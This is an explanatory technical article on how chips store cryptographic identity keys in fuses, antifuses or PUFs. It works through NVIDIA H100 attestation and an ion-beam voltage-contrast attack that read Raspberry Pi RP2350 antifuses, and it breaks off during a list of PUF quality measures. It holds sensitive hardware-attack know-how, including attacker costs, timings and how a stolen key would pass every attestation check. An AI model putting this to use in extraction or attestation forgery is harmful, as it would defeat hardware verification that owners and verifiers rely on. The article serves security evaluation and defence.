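# Physically unclonable functions and on-die key storage under invasive attack

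## How a chip proves its identity with a secret, and how to judge the secret's storage

On-die key storage means keeping a cryptographic secret inside an integrated circuit so that the chip can prove its identity. Manufacturers either write the secret into permanent memory on the chip, usually fuses or antifuses, or build in a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. A chip with a PUF derives the secret from that output each time it needs it. Smartcards, phones and data-centre processors rely on such secrets. So do schemes for verifying how AI hardware is used, because a report on what a chip is running can be trusted no more than the evidence that it came from that chip.

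A secret is hard to protect from an attacker who has the chip and can open its package, image its circuits, and probe or cut its wires. Judging the secret's storage against such an attacker requires knowing what the secret does, where it is in the silicon, and what the attacker gains by getting it.

### Keys, certificates and attestation

A digital signature needs a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the kind most chips use for this, the private key is a large random whole number *d*. The public key is a point on a curve, *Q = dG*, where *G* is a fixed point known to everyone and *dG* means *d* copies of *G* added together using the curve's rule for adding points. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but recovering *d* from *Q* is infeasible on a conventional computer with any publicly known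 method.

To sign a message, the signer computes a hash of it (a short digest that changes completely if the message changes at all) and combines that hash with *d*. Anyone with *Q* can check the signature without learning anything about *d*. A verifier can prevent old signatures from being reused by sending a fresh random number for the signer to include in the message.

A valid signature proves that somebody used *d*, but not that the chip did. A laptop holding *d* would produce signatures that no verifier could tell from the chip's, so concluding that the chip signed depends on *d* never having left it.

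A public key alone doesn't show which device it belongs to. The manufacturer provides that link with a certificate, which is a statement, signed with the manufacturer's private key, that a given public key belongs to a particular device it made. The verifier needs to know only the manufacturer's public key in advance. In practice, several certificates form a chain, each certifying the key used to sign the next.

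Attestation adds a statement about the chip's condition. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes a device with a built-in key pair and a vendor's certificate. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which compares the claims with a policy and then grants or withholds something. Trusted Computing Group points out that attestations do nothing for security if the verifier merely logs them where nobody looks. The chip's root of trust is the part that holds the secret and supports all these claims.

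### A worked case: the NVIDIA H100

The H100 is a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. It was the first GPU to offer confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. It is a good example because NVIDIA has disclosed where the secret is stored. Each H100 has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. NVIDIA burns the private identity key into the chip's fuses and keeps the public key for the certificate. Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing follow the same general pattern, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a software vendor's summary. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also list a confidential-computing mode as generally available on the newer Blackwell B200.

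Most of the rest is proprietary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver and intercepting the certificates and reports that passed through it. On their account, the GPU first runs unchangeable start-up code, then loads and authenticates NVIDIA-signed firmware. It mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of that firmware to derive another key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

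The verifier is a program inside the customer's protected virtual machine. It works through these checks in order:

1. It collects five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the device identity come from the GPU; the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. The verifier throws away the root it received and substitutes its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
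2. It checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root, and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any certificate along the way.
3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature on it. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with data identifying the driver and firmware versions.
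4. It fetches NVIDIA's signed lists of the correct values for those versions, validates them, and compares the records with them. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything agrees, the user can put the GPU into service.

The fused secret is the only part of this procedure that depends on the physical chip. Someone who extracted the identity key could generate an attestation key on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate for it, fill in the 64 records with the values NVIDIA publishes as correct, and sign the report. Every check would pass without any flaw in the cryptography, whatever the real GPU was doing and even if there were no GPU.

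Revocation is the remedy, but someone has to notice the theft first. It also works less well offline. NVIDIA offers local verification for machines with no outside connection but warns that their revocation data may be stale.

The published security analysis of the H100 does not assess how hard it would be to extract the secret. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats that its confidential computing addresses. Gu and colleagues assume that the adversary may tap the connection between processor and GPU, load other firmware or remove the GPU from the machine. They exclude opening the package to probe inside, arguing that dense multi-layer packaging makes this difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), called such probing highly impractical in real-world scenarios.

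Neither version includes a test of that judgement, and both concern a cloud attacker who wants the data passing through a running GPU. Ruining the chip ends that attacker's attempt. Someone who wants identity keys and owns a number of GPUs can ruin several while learning the method, so although the exclusion may be reasonable for cloud customers, it doesn't show how safe the key is.

Secrecy about the design hinders both attackers and outside evaluators. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the chip produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents point to one and a company talk points to the other. They consider the difference irrelevant to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it affects where someone with a probe would look.

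### Stored bits and regenerated secrets

A stored key is supposed to be permanent and private. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's identity key as unique, immutable and accessible only to a single security processor. Fuse bits read the same every time, so the chip needs no circuitry to correct them. The key's privacy depends on on-chip circuits that block all other access to the bits, but an attacker who examines the fuse array directly bypasses those circuits. Programming a fuse or an antifuse changes it physically, and the change persists when the power is off.

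PUFs were meant to leave no stored key for an attacker to find. *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, a 2014 tutorial by Herder, Yu and colleagues, gives four arguments for them. The secret exists in digital form only while the chip has power, so an attacker must extract it from a live device. Invasive work is likely to disturb the physical properties that generate the secret, so the chip needs no permanently powered tamper sensors. The circuits are simple, and they avoid the expense of secure non-volatile memory. The case has changed little since. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) still contrasts a fingerprint that needs no key in memory with stored keys that attackers can extract.

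These arguments are not equally strong. The cost argument compares PUFs with electrically erasable memory, which needs extra manufacturing steps, and with battery-backed memory, which needs constant power, so it does not apply to fuses in the same way. The point about power holds by construction, but it only limits when an attack can happen. The claim about disturbance is empirical. *PUFs at a Glance* (Rührmair and Holcomb, 2014) says only that many PUFs "have been assumed to be tamper sensitive", and it also reports that attackers had already read the cells of a powered SRAM PUF with laser stimulation.

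### Where PUFs came from

The idea of identifying an object by its random physical structure predates its use in chips. Herder and colleagues describe a Cold War proposal to identify nuclear weapons by spraying a thin coat of light-reflecting particles on each one. Inspectors would light the surface from several angles, record the interference patterns, and compare them with those seen at a later visit. Even someone who knew the angles and the patterns was presumed unable to reproduce the arrangement of particles.

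In 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned this into a cryptographic device, which they called a physical one-way function. It was a clear epoxy token containing tiny glass spheres. MIT News reported that the spheres' positions amounted to around a trillion bits of data. Laser light scatters off the spheres and forms a speckle pattern, which a computer reduces to a key. Shifting the beam or changing its angle produces a different pattern. Rührmair and Holcomb give the designers' estimate as about 10<sup>10</sup> independent challenge-response pairs, each consisting of an input and the output it produced. A bank could record some of these pairs before issuing a card with such a token, later ask the card for a few of the responses, and cross each pair off its list after use.

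The token also gave the first evidence for tamper sensitivity. When the group drilled a hole about a millimetre deep into one, 46 per cent of the bits in its key changed, compared with 25 per cent on an ordinary re-reading. However, Herder and colleagues observe that someone can detach an optical token from one processor and attach it to another, and the second processor then passes for the first.

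The remedy was to use disorder in the chip itself. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), also at MIT, used the slightly different times that signals take to travel through nominally identical chips, which vary randomly by 5 per cent or more. Their definition requires the function to be quick to evaluate on the device. It also requires that an attacker who has made a feasible number of measurements (one that grows polynomially with the size of the device), and no longer has the device, can learn only a negligible amount about the response to a randomly chosen challenge. They built such circuits in field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the user can configure, and showed that comparing delays with one another, instead of measuring each alone, kept the responses usable as the temperature changed.

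Gassend and colleagues also gave the physical argument behind the claim that opening a chip spoils its PUF. The layers above a wire affect the speed of its signals through electromagnetic coupling, so removing them changes the delays. A probe brought close to the circuit also couples to it. In 2002 the group still planned to test this protective effect on real chips. The argument concerns delay circuits and does not automatically extend to PUFs that rely on other properties.

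### Weak and strong PUFs

PUFs have since divided into two families, called "weak" and "strong." The names are misleading because they refer to how many challenges a PUF accepts, not how secure it is.

A weak PUF has one challenge or a few. The standard case is the SRAM PUF, which uses static random-access memory, the fast memory found on nearly every processor. Each cell is a pair of cross-coupled circuits that holds a 0 or a 1. At power-up, small mismatches between its transistors tip the cell towards one value, usually the same one each time. A thousand cells yield a thousand bits, and the only challenge is switching the power on. Some cells give different values at different power-ups, so the chip has to correct errors before it can use the result as a key. The response has to stay inside the chip, and Rührmair and Holcomb's definition requires that an adversary have no access to it even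 while holding the hardware.

A strong PUF accepts too many challenges for anyone to try them all, and anyone with the device may submit them. The standard example is the arbiter PUF. Two copies of a signal race through a row of *k* stages, and at each stage one bit of the challenge determines whether they stay on their paths or swap. A latch called the arbiter then outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on which copy arrives first. There are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible challenges, so the number grows exponentially with the number of delay stages, which *DUFT* (2026) gives as the mark of a strong PUF. The 128-stage circuit that Herder and colleagues illustrate accepts about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> challenges.

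A delay-based PUF can accept a large number of challenges and still be predictable, because all its responses come from the delays of a few hundred components. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, therefore lists resistance to prediction from observed challenge-response pairs as an additional requirement. Gassend and colleagues had thought that modelling a PUF from its responses was the most plausible attack, though they expected a significant barrier to it.

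Weak and strong PUFs are thus vulnerable to different attacks. An attacker can break a weak PUF by reading its response inside the chip, but Rührmair and Holcomb consider modelling attacks irrelevant to it because there are no further responses to predict. Modelling is the main threat to a strong PUF, and reading a response inside the chip matters much less. For a chip that has to sign attestation reports, the weak PUF is the natural substitute for fuses, because its corrected output can serve as an ordinary cryptographic key or as the seed of one.

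### The chip in cross-section, and three classes of attack

A chip is a slab of silicon with its transistors in a very thin layer on one face. Layers of metal wiring, a dozen or more in an advanced processor, sit above the transistors, separated by insulator and covered by a hard protective coat called the passivation. The silicon behind the transistors is bare and hundreds of micrometres thick, unless someone has ground it thinner.

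An attacker can approach the circuits from the front or the back of the chip. On the front, the upper wires hide the lower ones, and a designer can add a mesh of shielding wires on top. The back has no metal in the way, and silicon lets near-infrared light through, so a laser can reach the transistors without removing any circuitry. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so the back faces the cooler and is exposed first. The location of the secret also matters. The link of an eFuse lies in the wiring or in the conducting layer just below it, while the thin insulator of an antifuse and the cells of an SRAM PUF are at the transistor level.

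Attacks fall into three classes according to what they do to this structure. Non-invasive attacks leave the package closed. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage or the clock to make the processor skip or garble instructions, or measures its power consumption to infer what it is computing. Invasive attacks open the package and then alter or remove circuit layers. The attacker may cut through the passivation to land a probe on a wire, strip the metal to photograph what is underneath, or rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that images, cuts and deposits material with a fine beam of ions. Semi-invasive attacks, which Skorobogatov defined in 2001 (*Semi-Invasive Attacks*), open the package but leave the passivation and the circuits intact. They use lasers, ultraviolet light, X-rays or electromagnetic fields. Grinding down the bare silicon at the back of the chip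 is also semi-invasive, because it removes no circuit layer.

Skorobogatov estimated that invasive attacks take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory with highly qualified staff, while semi-invasive attacks take a reasonably short time and use much cheaper equipment. The slides *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011) rank the attack classes simply as low-cost, affordable and expensive. This ranking suits the smartcards and microcontrollers that Skorobogatov considered in 2001. It may not hold for a large processor with far smaller transistors, because the classes are based on how much an attack damages the chip and correspond only loosely to price.

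### Four questions for any storage type

It matters whether the secret can be read with the power off, because an unpowered chip cannot run a sensor, sound an alarm or erase anything, and the attacker can take months. If the secret appears only while the chip is running, the attacker has to open the package, and perhaps thin the silicon, while keeping the circuit working, and any tamper-responsive defence has a chance to act.

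An attack is harder to detect if the chip still works afterwards. A working GPU can go back in its rack and answer the next inspection as before, but if the GPU is destroyed, its owner has to explain why it is missing from the inventory. Skorobogatov makes the related point about non-invasive attacks that an owner who does not notice the theft of a key is unlikely to revoke it before someone abuses it.

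A single figure for the cost of an attack is nearly useless, because the first chip costs more than later ones of the same model. The cost of the first includes finding the secret on the die, working out the order of the bits and spoiling samples along the way. Later chips need only the repeatable part of the work. If the first costs *F* and each further one *c*, then *n* chips cost *F* + (*n* − 1)*c*, and for large *n* the average cost per chip approaches *c*, however large *F* was. A separate key in every device, as in the H100, forces the attacker to pay *c* each time but does not keep *c* high.

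The final question is whether a stolen secret works outside the chip. Some attacks only make a chip misuse its key, for example by tricking it into signing a false report. The attacker then needs that chip for every signature, whereas someone who has extracted the key can sign on any computer. A PUF has no advantage over a fuse here. Herder and colleagues acknowledge that any device can emulate a one-challenge PUF once its response is known. An attacker can also emulate a strong PUF with a mathematical model that predicts its responses. The word "unclonable" refers to the physical circuit, which an attacker doesn't need to copy to impersonate the chip.

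## Reading fuses and antifuses when the chip is switched off

The difficulty of reading fuses or antifuses in an unpowered chip depends on how programming changed the cell's material. In some cells, the damage is plainly visible under a microscope. In the antifuses of modern chips, the damage is a breach in an insulator about a nanometre thick, and much of the industry treated these antifuses as unreadable for years.

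Chipmakers favour fuses and antifuses because modern designs fit an unmodified manufacturing process. One alternative, mask ROM, stores its bits in the chip's layout, so every chip made from one set of masks holds the same data, and video-game archivists routinely recover its contents from photographs. Another, battery-backed memory, can erase itself when someone tampers with it but needs constant power.

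### What programming leaves behind

The simplest cell is the laser fuse, a metal strip in the top wiring layer that the manufacturer either leaves whole or cuts with a laser before packaging the chip. Anyone who opens the package can read the fuse with an optical microscope (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*). Laser fuses are too large for modern processes, and nobody can program them after packaging.

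A metal fuse works like the fuse in a car. A high current melts a thin wire and leaves a gap. In a memory chip from the 1970s, the gap is about 700 nanometres wide and visible under an optical microscope. To see a smaller fuse, the attacker has to remove any wiring above it and then use a scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a surface.

The silicide eFuse lies lower, in the polysilicon layer that also forms the transistors' gates. The polysilicon link has a thin coat of silicide, a compound of silicon and a metal, which carries most of the current. A strong current moves the silicide towards one end by electromigration, leaving a stretch of bare polysilicon. The link still conducts, but much less well. In one design its resistance rises from 150 ohms to more than 3,000, and the chip senses the difference. Once the layers above are removed,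 the bare stretch is visible under an electron microscope because the heavy metal atoms in the silicide scatter more electrons back than silicon does. One published image of this kind comes from a reliability study of fuses on a 65 nm process, so manufacturers' engineers have long looked at eFuses this way.

An antifuse starts as an open circuit, with an insulator between two conductors. A programming voltage, typically between 6 and 10.5 volts, ruptures the insulator and connects them. Early antifuses were built in the chip's wiring and used comparatively thick layers, so the ruptured path was visible in cross-section under an electron microscope. They also needed extra manufacturing steps. Current designs use the gate insulator of an ordinary transistor, which requires no extra steps. That insulator can be as thin as one nanometre, while a scanning electron microscope typically resolves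 features of 1 to 20 nanometres, so programmed and blank cells look the same.

Engineers often call antifuses "fuses" too, so anyone assessing a chip such as the H100, whose identity key is in "fuses", has to find out which kind it uses.

### Why antifuses had a reputation for secrecy

A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of material, can show the ruptured insulator directly, but each slice must first be cut from the chip with an ion beam. A commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 per specimen, for about a day's work. At one specimen per bit, imaging a 256-bit key would cost about $768,000. The study's own estimate is more than half a million dollars, assuming the attacker already knows where in the memory the key is.

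That estimate depends on the layout. A specimen is about ten micrometres wide and can contain several neighbouring cells. The cells in the chip described below are about half a micrometre across, so a key whose bits lay side by side might need far fewer slices, if each slice included the rupture in every cell. A trade article from 2000 overestimated the difficulty by much more. It assumed that every cross-section used up a whole chip, so that reading 800,000 antifuses would take 800,000 chips. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that it would take a few dozen at most.

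An attacker can also measure a cell's resistance with microscopic needles. This always works if the needles are precise enough, because a memory cell's two states must differ electrically. Probing is much cheaper than slicing when the key is short and its location is known. But the needles measure one bit at a time, so reading the whole memory to find the key is impractical.

Vendors used these difficulties as a selling point. Synopsys, which licenses antifuse memory designs to chipmakers, wrote that the state of its cells was "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques". Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* presents antifuse memory as the most secure kind of embedded memory. Skorobogatov, whose classification of attacks is standard in the field, took a similar view of antifuses. Zonenberg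 and colleagues know of a well-regarded security-testing firm whose policy was to assume that attackers could easily extract data from eFuses but could not extract it from antifuses at all.

All of this depended on the rupture being hard to see, or on cells being hard to measure individually. But the chip reads a bit by testing whether charge can flow through the cell, and an attacker with the right instrument can run much the same test on thousands of cells at once without seeing the rupture.

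### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, provided an opportunity to try this. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar, and offered 10,000 dollars to the first person to retrieve a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within the month allowed, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*.

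Three of the four entries, and a fifth attack by a firm Raspberry Pi had hired, disturbed a running chip with voltage changes, laser light or electromagnetic pulses. One needed only a well-timed drop in the antifuse memory's power supply, which restarted the chip with debugging switched on and its secrets readable. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists fixes in later revisions of the chip for these four attacks. It lists none for the remaining entry, in which a team from the security company IOActive read the antifuses with a focused ion beam.

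Attackers normally take the cheapest route, so the ion beam added little danger to the first RP2350s, whose secrets could already be extracted by manipulating the power supply at the right moment. It becomes the important attack once a chip's maker has fixed the other weaknesses.

IOActive chose the RP2350 because anyone can buy it without signing a confidentiality agreement and program its antifuses, and because it is cheap enough to ruin several. TSMC makes the chip on a 40 nm process, and the antifuse block is a standard Synopsys design. The block stores 4,096 words of 24 bits in 24 planes, each holding one bit position from every word. A typical product would store its firmware decryption key there, because the firmware itself is in a separate flash chip whose contents anyone can copy.

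### How voltage contrast separates the bits

Each cell is a single modified transistor. A control wire, the word line, runs over it and serves as its gate. The insulator under the gate is thick except at one end, where it is thin. To program the cell, the chip puts a high voltage on the word line and grounds the other side, which ruptures only the thin part. To read it, the chip applies a lower voltage to the word line, which switches the transistor on. If the thin insulator has ruptured, current flows from the word line through the rupture and the transistor to an output wire, the bit line, and the chip registers a 1. Otherwise the bit line stays low and the chip registers a 0.

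To carry out the attack, the team opened the package and removed the wiring above the antifuse array, exposing the small metal contacts that had joined the cells to their bit lines. They then scanned the array with a weak beam of positive ions. The beam knocks electrons out of the surface, and the instrument builds its image from those that reach a detector. Areas where positive charge has built up pull the electrons back and look dark, while areas where the charge can drain away look bright.

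This effect is called passive voltage contrast when the imaging beam is the only source of charge. In the RP2350, the beam also charges the word lines just enough to switch the transistors partly on. Charge landing on the contact of a programmed cell then escapes through the transistor and the ruptured insulator, so the contact appears bright, while the contact of a blank cell appears dark because the charge cannot escape. The bright and dark contacts differed by more than 100 shades of grey, enough for software to read the bits reliably.

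The team had expected programmed cells to look dark instead, because in normal operation a programmed cell drives its bit line to a high voltage. They proposed the explanation above afterwards, based on the brightness of the word lines. The readout doesn't depend on this explanation, because they determined which shade meant 1 by imaging chips whose contents they knew.

Reading this cell depends on the sign of the beam's charge. A scanning electron microscope deposits negative charge, which holds every transistor off and makes all the contacts look alike. Researchers had used voltage contrast in an electron microscope to read 350 nm flash memory, and failure analysts had used it with ion beams to find defects in memory chips. Zonenberg and colleagues found no earlier use of voltage contrast to read antifuses.

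### Time, money and chips

The team first wrote distinctive patterns into chips of their own and compared them with the images to learn which contact held which bit. This took two chips and about three days. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, IOActive's white paper on the attack (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks for all the preparatory work, including developing the process.

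After that, the attack needs one target chip. The conference paper gives the time as a day of sample preparation and a few hours on the ion beam, and the white paper gives one to two days for a small item such as a key. To test how the attack scales, the team read a complete plane of 4,096 bits in about an hour. That hour includes the final removal of material inside the instrument but not opening the package or polishing the chip. At that rate, reading all 24 planes would take about 24 hours, which agrees with the extra day the white paper allows for the whole memory.

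An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, but few attackers need to buy one when they can rent time by the hour. The University of Washington charged commercial users 200 dollars an hour for the machine and 165 dollars an hour for staff assistance, so five assisted hours would cost 1,825 dollars and 24 would cost 8,760. Even with wages for the preparation, extracting a key costs a small fraction of the half-million dollars that slicing would take.

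In the earlier formula for *n* chips, *F* + (*n* − 1)*c*, *F* is at most a few weeks of skilled work and *c* is a day or two. *F* has since fallen for the RP2350 because the team published its findings about the memory's layout so that others could repeat the work.

The attack destroys the chip and may fail to recover the key. IOActive calls the chance of damage small and suggests buying several samples, while Raspberry Pi, in its data sheet, calls the chance of losing the contents moderate. Neither gives a failure rate. The array is fragile, and every antifuse in it turned into a 1 when the team tried another method of removing layers. Spare samples help only if all the chips hold the same key, because a mistake on a chip with its own key destroys the only copy on the device.

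Every published reading comes from a chip whose contents the team knew. In one, 32 bits recovered from the image matched the factory calibration data read through the chip's normal interface. The access locks that protect a customer's key would not change the image.

### Two cells behind one contact

The team recovered less than the full memory. Cells in the RP2350 sit back to back in pairs, with each pair sharing one contact. The beam switches on both transistors together, so charge drains away if either cell is programmed. The image therefore gives the logical OR of the two bits, which is 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. This is why Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated extraction.

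How much protection the pairing gives depends on what is in the partner cells, as a four-bit key shows:

| Key bits | Partner bits | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0000 (blank) | 1010 |
| 1010 | 0110 (unrelated data) | 1110 |
| 1010 | 0101 (complement of the key) | 1111 |

If the partners are blank, an attacker can read the key directly from the image. Zonenberg and colleagues think this is common in practice, because the chip sets access permissions per 64-word page, and developers are likely to give a key its own page and leave the rest of that page empty.

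If the partners hold unrelated data, each 0 in the image reveals a key bit of 0, and each 1 leaves the key bit uncertain. The white paper suggests that the remaining possibilities may be few enough to search, but that is true only in favourable cases. When key and partner are both random, a quarter of the positions show 0. In the rest, the key bit is 1 with probability two-thirds. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.69 of a bit per position, or about 88 bits for a 128-bit key and 176 for a 256-bit key, and neither is practical to search. If the attacker knows the partner data, every position where the partner is 0 reveals the key bit. About half the key remains unknown, which is 64 bits for a 128-bit key and within reach of a well-funded search.

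IOActive and Raspberry Pi both recommend the fix in the third row of the table. Software stores the key in one half of the page and its complement, with every bit flipped, in the other. Each pair of cells then has exactly one programmed cell, so the image shows all 1s whatever the key is. The fix takes twice the space but doesn't require a new version of the chip.

Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) also describes a variant that stores a random value in one row and the exclusive-or of that value with the key in the other. (The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when they differ.) The chip then never reads the key directly from memory, which helps against attackers who measure its power consumption. The variant is weaker against the ion beam. If a key bit is 1, the paired cells differ and their contact is always bright. If it is 0, the cells are equal, and half the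 time both are blank and the contact is dark. A dark contact therefore reveals that the key bit is 0, which leaks a quarter of a random key on average. Raspberry Pi recommends the plain complement for protecting pairs.

Complementary storage would fail if an attacker read the two cells in a pair separately. IOActive expects grounding one word line to make this possible, because only the other cell in each pair would then switch on. In slides for an August 2025 conference, Zonenberg and colleagues reported that their first attempt had failed and they had not had time for another. They had also tried and failed to use brightness to tell pairs with two programmed cells from pairs with one. That method would not defeat complementary storage, because every pair would have exactly one programmed cell.

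Designers can make separate reading more laborious. The slides suggest scattering the key over many rows and combining the pieces, so that the attacker has to alter the circuit at nearly all of the 2,048 word lines. Raspberry Pi proposes storing a large block of complementary data, which the chip hashes to get the key. A single wrong bit would change the hash completely, so the attacker would have to read the whole block correctly. Both measures multiply the attacker's work on every chip, but no published attack has tested either.

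Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, which introduced a revised chip in July 2025, confirms that the antifuse weakness remains and describes the readout as painstaking and costly. The revision changed only the wiring layers. The expense matters to someone who wants the firmware of one cheap gadget, but a few thousand dollars would not deter anyone who wanted a valuable key. The company's white paper also quotes a data-sheet passage that says antifuses store data as a charge, like flash memory. This conflicts with the cell's design, which stores each bit as a permanent rupture.

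### Encrypting what the fuses hold

IOActive advises chip designers to stop storing long-lived secrets in readable form. If logic outside the memory encrypts the contents, an attacker using the ion beam recovers only ciphertext. The attacker then has to find the decryption key, which the designer can build into the pattern of logic gates. A few hundred bits of key among millions of irregularly placed gates are harder to locate than a memory, which stands out on the chip because of its regular layout. Wire shields over the memory offer much less protection, since the attacker removes the wiring before imaging.

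*Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's specification for an open root of trust in data-centre chips, has the manufacturer store a secret seed in the fuses as ciphertext. When the chip starts from cold, hardware decrypts the seed with a key that only the hardware can access, derives the chip's identity key from it, and immediately clears the decrypted seed. Software never has access to the seed. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, applies the same idea. Documentation in Google's Open Se Cura code repository describes lightweight scrambling of OpenTitan's secret memory partitions with a "global netlist constant", a fixed value in the chip's gates and connections.

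A key built into the gates is the same in every chip made from the same masks, so someone who reverse-engineers it once can decrypt the fuse contents of every later chip of that model. The defence therefore adds to *F*, perhaps greatly, but almost nothing to *c*. It is more useful against an attacker who wants one or two keys than against one who plans to extract hundreds. The key also exists in the manufacturer's design files, where an insider could find it without reverse-engineering a chip.

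The Caliptra specification also makes no guarantee against invasive attacks, and its threat model excludes those that remove the package or the chip's layers. Its table of threats includes fuse analysis by an expert, but lists shielding the fuse block as the countermeasure. It lists the encryption as a countermeasure to dishonest manufacturing and to tampering during start-up. Voltage contrast gets past a shield made of wires, so the encryption probably matters more against fuse analysis than the shield does.

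The specification also includes a defense against a leaked seed. A new owner can program random bits into two more fuse slots, and the chip derives a new identity using these bits. A thief who copied the seed earlier cannot compute that identity. This protects a buyer against theft in the supply chain, but it does not protect an outside verifier from the owner, who has the chip after both secrets are in the fuses and can extract them together.

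A decryption key that differs from chip to chip would also raise *c*, and Synopsys now sells such a design. Writing for the company, Balachandran (2026) says in *Strengthening Silicon-Level Security with the Synopsys Secure Storage Solution for OTP IP* that relying on antifuses alone is "proving insufficient" and that attackers can extract their contents even from an unpowered chip. The product encrypts the antifuse memory under a 256-bit key that an SRAM PUF regenerates at each start. Synopsys has an interest in selling this addition, and the article reports no attack on the combined system, but the article does abandon the position that the bits are practically undetectable.

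Encrypting the antifuse contents with a PUF key changes the attacker's task. The PUF key exists only while the chip runs, and the ion-beam readout destroys the chip, so an attacker would have to get the key from the live chip without damaging the antifuses, then image them. Alternatively, the attacker could ignore the antifuses and capture the decrypted secret while the chip is using it.

### A different key in every chip

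Zonenberg and colleagues consider designing the system so that no chip holds a very valuable secret a better measure than encryption. If a million devices share one firmware decryption key, an attacker who spends a day or two on one of them can expose the firmware of all of them. Giving each device its own key limits the attacker to the secrets of the one device they took apart.

Public-key cryptography can remove the need to store some secrets on the chip. To check that firmware is genuine, the RP2350 needs only a hash of the maker's public key, and an attacker gains nothing by reading it. Attestation still requires a secret, because the chip needs a private key to sign with. If each chip has its own key, as each H100 does, an attacker who steals one key can impersonate only that chip.

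### Beyond one cell design at 40 nm

The published experiments cover one Synopsys cell design on one TSMC process. Zonenberg and colleagues infer from them that the method applies broadly across manufacturers, process nodes and cell designs, and that it would recover each bit individually, rather than an OR of bits, from memories that give each cell its own contact. When the results came out in January 2025, Raspberry Pi noted that IOActive had not yet tried other antifuse blocks or nodes. The conference paper also says that further research is needed to establish which memories the method can read.

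The physics supports part of the inference. Any antifuse has to conduct when programmed and insulate when blank, and voltage contrast responds to that difference. The surrounding circuit affects whether the difference shows up in an image. An electron beam failed on the RP2350 because it could not charge the word lines enough to switch on the transistors. A cell that uses the opposite type of transistor, or that leaks more current, might need a different beam or show no contrast. Smaller contacts would also require a finer image from a beam that wears away the surface as it scans.

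Antifuses are now available on processes well below 40 nm. In June 2025, eMemory, a competing supplier, announced that its NeoFuse memory had qualified on TSMC's 3 nm-generation N3P process and offered it for AI chips (eMemory, 2025).

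## Making a key from a physically unclonable function

A chip with a PUF regenerates its key from small accidental differences between its components, so there is no ruptured insulator for an attacker to find with an ion beam. But the measurement varies slightly each time, and a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore corrects the errors using helper data, which it stores openly and which reveals some information about the key. How much secrecy remains depends on how random the chip's cells are, so a 128-bit PUF key may be much weaker than its length suggests.

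### How mismatch becomes bits

The two cross-coupled circuits in an SRAM cell are inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and the reverse, so the cell settles with one output high and the other low. Each inverter has a transistor that pulls its output up once the supply exceeds a threshold voltage. At power-on, the transistor with the lower threshold turns on first and shuts the other one off. The mismatch that determines the power-up value is therefore the difference between these two thresholds. If it is very small, electrical noise determines the value instead, which is why some cells are unstable.

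A ring-oscillator PUF compares the frequencies of two identically drawn ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates with an odd number of inversions. A signal comes back inverted after each trip round the loop, so the output keeps switching at a frequency set by the gates' delays. The PUF counts each loop's cycles over the same short time and outputs 1 if the first loop was faster and 0 otherwise. The comparison cancels much of the effect of temperature, as it did in the first silicon PUFs.

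In *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018) built such a PUF in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Their loops of eight delay elements averaged 277 MHz and ranged from 218 to 303 MHz, while repeated measurements of any one loop had a standard deviation of at most 5 MHz. Each count lasted about five microseconds, or about 1,400 cycles. Unlike a single reading of an SRAM cell, the size of the difference between two counts indicates how reliable the bit is, because noise seldom reverses a large difference.

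### Measuring a PUF's quality

Engineers judge a PUF by four properties:

- **Uniqueness** is the share of bits that differ between two chips, ideally 50 per cent.
- **Reliability** is how well a chip reproduces its own response. The usual measure is the share of bits that differ from a reference reading, ideally zero.
- **Bias** is the departure from equal numbers of 0s and 1s.
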